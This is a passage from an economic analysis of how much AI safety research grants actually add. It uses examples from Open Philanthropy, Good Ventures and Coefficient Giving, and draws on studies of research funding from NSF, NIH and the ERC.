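| Students | The same thesis questions | Extra students on other subjects | More safety theses and first jobs | Students on other funding also move to safety |
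| After the money ends | The experiments continue, perhaps without the label | Safety research continues on other money | Safety research shrinks in the lab, but former students continue elsewhere | The professor continues and looks for new money |

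## How the terms of a grant affect what it adds

Additionality is hard to measure after the fact, but a funder can choose terms that are likely to raise it. Each of these terms costs money or reduces the professor's freedom to choose good research.

### Terms that make a restriction bind

In the budget model, a restriction has no effect until the grant exceeds what the lab would freely spend on safety. For the lab with $3.0 million a year and $500,000 of existing safety work, that threshold is $600,000 a year. A grant of $600,000 adds only $100,000 of safety research, but each dollar beyond that adds another dollar of it, so a grant of $1 million adds $500,000. If the funder split the $1 million equally among three such labs, it would add about $167,000 in total.

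However, $1 million a year pays for about ten more students, and few professors could supervise that many. Open Philanthropy gave Bengio all the money he said he could use, and a grant large enough for its restrictions to change what he did might have been more than his lab could spend well.

A funder can also pay for a new post. Liang led Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, a project that runs language models through many different tests. According to Longterm Wiki, which reproduces Open Philanthropy's grant descriptions, the project received $250,000 for "an additional engineer". The lab can't meet that condition by charging an existing engineer's salary to the grant, and the funder can check by counting engineers. But the lab may have been about to hire an engineer with other money, and someone has to pay the new engineer's salary when the grant ends.

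A funder can also choose a topic that nobody else pays for. Open Philanthropy's *Mila — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2021 grant of $237,931 for postdocs and students to study whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve moral consideration. Few machine learning labs had other money for this, so the grant probably displaced little existing work. But a topic may lack funders because it isn't promising, and students who specialize in it may struggle to find jobs.

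Technical safety now has fewer topics of this kind. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a fund called the Alignment Project. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the fund's total at £27 million, from several contributors. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* announces $7.5 million for the fund.

Disclosure of a lab's other funding lets the funder require the lab to maintain its own safety spending as a condition of the grant. Suppose the lab with $500,000 of safety work had to keep spending $400,000 of its own money on safety. In the model, this would raise the additionality of a $335,000 grant from 17% to 70%. American education law similarly requires schools to use certain federal aid to supplement their other spending, not replace it. A professor might reasonably object to a foundation controlling gifts the lab raised elsewhere.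 The grant condition also works less well if the professor was already planning to increase safety spending.

Finally, a grant can buy some of the professor's time by paying for someone else to teach. Liang's plan to spend 20% of his research time on safety gave him no more research time. At $30,000 a month with benefits, a fifth of a nine-month year costs $54,000, or about $86,000 with overhead at the Texas rate. That is about a quarter of a $335,000 award and nearly the cost of one student. Paying for this time adds research hours, but the professor can spend them on something other than safety unless the funder can check.

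### Planning grants and renewals

Liang's first grant, of $25,000, paid for planning rather than research. According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Percy Liang Planning Grant*, it allowed him to spend significant time helping the funder decide whether to make a much larger award. The planning grant was less than 2% of the size of that award, but it may have influenced his plans too, since a professor who has to explain why a problem matters may come to take it more seriously.

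*Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) compared the text of 21 calls for proposals on specific topics from a Swedish research foundation with papers by the applicants and by similar scientists who hadn't applied. Over the next five years, the applicants' papers moved toward the call's topic by 0.12 standard deviations more than the other scientists' papers did. Applicants who were turned down moved about as far as those who got the grant.

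Mancuso and Broström think that writing a proposal gives scientists new ideas and contacts, which they pursue with other money if the proposal is rejected. Alternatively, scientists may apply when they already intend to move toward a topic. The applicants weren't moving toward it any faster before the call, but a recent change of plan wouldn't have shown up in their earlier papers. The result also conflicts with Myers's finding that NIH winners moved closer to the call than losers did, at least for a few years. The two studies cover different fields and measure similarity differently.

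Open Philanthropy could have made 53 planning grants with the money it spent on Liang's four-year award. But a shift of 0.12 standard deviations is small, and professors may put serious effort into a proposal only if it could lead to a large award. A funder could combine many planning grants with a few large awards.

Renewal conditions can influence a professor after the money has arrived. Open Philanthropy said it would probably not renew Mila's award if Bengio used half or more of the money on directions it didn't find particularly promising. If meeting this condition raised the chance of another $1.6 million from 20% to 80%, meeting it would be worth $960,000 to the lab on average, which is a strong incentive, though weaker for a lab with plenty of other funders.

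The condition governed how Mila used the grant, but did not ensure that the grant added any safety research. A lab could meet the condition by using the grant to pay students who were already doing promising safety research. The condition also let Bengio spend almost half the money on ideas that the funder doubted.

Both recipients later got larger yearly grants. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)* lists $1.5 million over three years for Liang, raising his yearly funding from about $334,000 to $500,000. Open Philanthropy gave Mila $2 million over two years for AI safety research, or $1 million a year, up from $600,000 a year under the 2017 award. The later awards suggest that Open Philanthropy was satisfied with the research, but they don't show what either lab would have done without the first grant.

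### What tight terms give up

If Open Philanthropy had specified in 2017 which experiments Liang would run, displacement would have been easier to detect, but Open Philanthropy would have lost much of the benefit of his judgment.

The value of a grant depends on both how much research it adds and how good that research is. Suppose an open grant has 40% additionality and a tightly specified one has 90%. The open grant is better only if the professor's freedom makes each added dollar of research more than 2.25 times as valuable. That could easily be true for exploratory work, where the most useful question may not be known at the start, but it is less likely when the funder already knows what it wants.

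Liang's later funding fits this pattern. According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark*, he won the $2,937,000 grant for a cybersecurity benchmark through a call for benchmarks of this kind. A funder can specify a benchmark in advance and check whether the lab has built it, which it can't do for a new idea about how to align AI.

Tight terms also affect who accepts the money. A professor with many other offers can refuse a grant that dictates experiments, while one who had already planned those experiments gives up nothing by accepting. A funder that specifies the work in detail may therefore attract labs that would have done it anyway.

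### Junior and senior recipients

A funder can also look for researchers who have less other funding to reallocate. In 2021 Open Philanthropy supported several early-career researchers working on adversarial robustness. Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* lists $320,000 over three years for Robin Jia. Open Philanthropy also gave Dimitris Tsipras at Stanford $330,792 over three years and gave $87,829 for Aditi Raghunathan's postdoctoral research at Berkeley. Jia's and Tsipras's awards were each about a third as large per year as Liang's first one.

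These researchers probably had fewer grants to rearrange, although a new professor often has flexible start-up money from the university. But they had all studied robustness before, and Jia and Raghunathan had done their PhDs under Liang, so they might have continued the same research on another salary. The awards may have mattered more by letting them hire help or stay at a university.

The best-known evidence that grants do more for junior researchers comes from economics. Arora and Gambardella (2005), in *The Impact of NSF Support for Basic Research In Economics*, studied 1,473 applications to NSF between 1985 and 1990, of which 414 won. They gave each paper points for the quality of its journal and divided the points among the coauthors. A paper by one author in the *American Economic Review*, for example, counted for about 34 points. An earlier version of the study, Arora and Gambardella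 (1996), estimates how much a typical winner would have lost without the grant:

| Years since PhD | Average points in the five years after winning | Estimated loss without the grant | Loss as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 122.3 | 46 | 38% |
| 6–10 | 107.7 | 31 | 29% |
| 11–15 | 84.2 | 18.6 | 22% |
| 16 or more | 93.6 | 5.5 | 6% |

These figures probably overstate the effect of the grants, because NSF tries to fund the most able applicants, and ability is hard to measure. The bias may be worst for young researchers, whose ability is harder to judge from their few publications. Arora and Gambardella also had no data on the applicants' other funding, so they couldn't tell whether NSF's money had attracted other grants or displaced them.

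Medical grants show a similar pattern. In the 2007 version of their NIH study, Jacob and Lefgren found that a postdoctoral fellowship and a standard research grant each led to about one extra publication over five years. That was a 20% increase for the postdocs and 7% for the grant holders, and a fellowship costs far less.

European studies are less encouraging. *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant* (Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues, 2023) compared winners and losers near the cutoff for large European Research Council grants and found no significant overall effect on productivity. IZA, the economics institute that published the paper, notes an exception for early-career physicists. *Getting off to a flying start* (Non, van Honk and colleagues, 2022) studied a Dutch grant that sent early-career researchers abroad and also found no significant effect on their performance.

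All of these studies measure how much researchers published, but a safety funder also cares what they published about. On that question, the Swedish study's results favor funding senior researchers. Junior winners, especially men, tended to drift away from the call's topic compared with junior applicants who lost, while senior winners showed no clear difference from senior losers. The evidence for this drift is weak, but a plausible explanation is that junior researchers have less invested in any one subject, so they can more easily move into a funder's topic and leave it later.

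### Lab gifts, compute credits and a new organization

Some newer awards support a whole lab without trying to control individual projects. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* describes a $775,000 gift in February 2025 to Anca Dragan's lab, which works on AI agents that interact with people. If the lab would spend half of any new money on safety, half of such a gift adds to safety research. Dragan also has no reason to relabel existing work as safety research. The gift can still displace other funding if she applies for fewer grants as a result.

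Compute credits can buy fewer things. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), from the AI company Thinking Machines, offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning models. The credits are for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A lab can't use them to pay a robotics student, but if it was already going to spend $20,000 on Tinker, the first $20,000 of credits frees $20,000 in cash for anything.

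Thinking Machines deliberately left its list of topics open and invites projects that more credits could accelerate. Credits therefore suit a lab that has a student and an idea but not enough computing power, and may add very little to a lab that lacks students.

Coefficient Giving has also funded a new organization, Resolution, a nonprofit that combines mathematical theory, experiments and AI agents to work on alignment. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a 2026 award worth about 120 times Liang's first one. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. Resolution has no older program for the grant to displace, and Coefficient Giving is its only funder so far. From its accounts alone, the additionality would therefore appear to be 100%.

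But most of its founders were already working on alignment, either on UK AISI's alignment team or at Timaeus, a research group that Open Philanthropy had also funded. Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce and that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people as other groups. It aims for the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. If it reached 60 staff, 40 of whom would otherwise have done similar work elsewhere, it would have added 20 researchers, not counting anyone their old employers hired to replace them.

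The $52 million condition doesn't solve this problem if it rewards hiring regardless of where people come from. Coefficient Giving could have paid extra for hires from outside AI safety, but those hires would know less about the subject. Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, so the grant is also unlikely to expand the pool by training beginners.

The grant could still add a lot of research if it makes the same people more productive. Resolution expects researchers to progress faster when they work together and have more computing power. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that Resolution spent an estimated $135,000 on AI use in about a week to produce a computer-checked version of a major mathematical theorem. Buying computing power also doesn't take a researcher away from another safety group.

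### Is a fully fungible grant worthless?

If a lab receives $335,000 for safety, withdraws $335,000 of its own money from safety and spends it all on computer vision, the funder has in effect paid for computer vision. The grant then seems worthless if the funder doesn't value that research. But this argument applies only to a lab that would spend none of any extra money on safety. Most labs would spend at least some, even if the grant were fully fungible.

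The grant may still have other benefits, but they would need to be large to justify the spending. An early-career award costs about $110,000 a year. If each year of an award added a full year of safety research, the $1.34 million that Liang received could have funded about 12 researcher-years instead.

One possible benefit is legitimacy. If seeing a respected professor accept safety money led three students at other universities to spend four extra years each on safety, that would match the 12 researcher-years. This is plausible for 2017, when few prominent researchers took the subject seriously. But the grant would deserve credit only if the students were responding to the award itself, since the professor could have praised safety research without it. This benefit is probably smaller now that governments and large AI companies openly fund alignment. When Open Philanthropy renewed Liang's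 support, it cited technical progress and the pipeline of younger researchers, but no longer mentioned establishing the field.

Another benefit is access to the professor. Open Philanthropy planned as many as 56 updates and informal talks with Liang over four years. If it got nothing else from the grant, each conversation would have cost about $24,000, nearly as much as the planning grant. That could be worthwhile for a funder with $100 million to give away, since advice that made its other grants 1.3% more valuable would cover the total cost. But this holds only if the professor would not give the same advice for less, and Liang had already changed the program officer's mind about one line of research before the large award.

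The value of a professor's goodwill is harder to estimate. Open Philanthropy expected Bengio to encourage his lab to join the AI safety community, and thought the lab's members could contribute to future workshops. Goodwill justifies a grant only if it leads the professor to do something important that they wouldn't have done otherwise. Bengio's later work on the dangers of AI would count if the grant had led to it, but he attributes his change of focus to ChatGPT. A funder that mainly wants goodwill has little reason to restrict the money, since an unrestricted gift would please the professor at least as much.

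The freed money may also pay for useful research. If the funder values a dollar of the lab's other work a tenth as much as a dollar of safety research, a $335,000 grant that frees an equal amount for other work is worth $33,500 to the funder. The grant would be worth its full cost only if the funder valued the lab's other work about as highly as safety research. In that case, the funder could drop the restriction and support the whole lab, as Open Philanthropy did with Dragan's.
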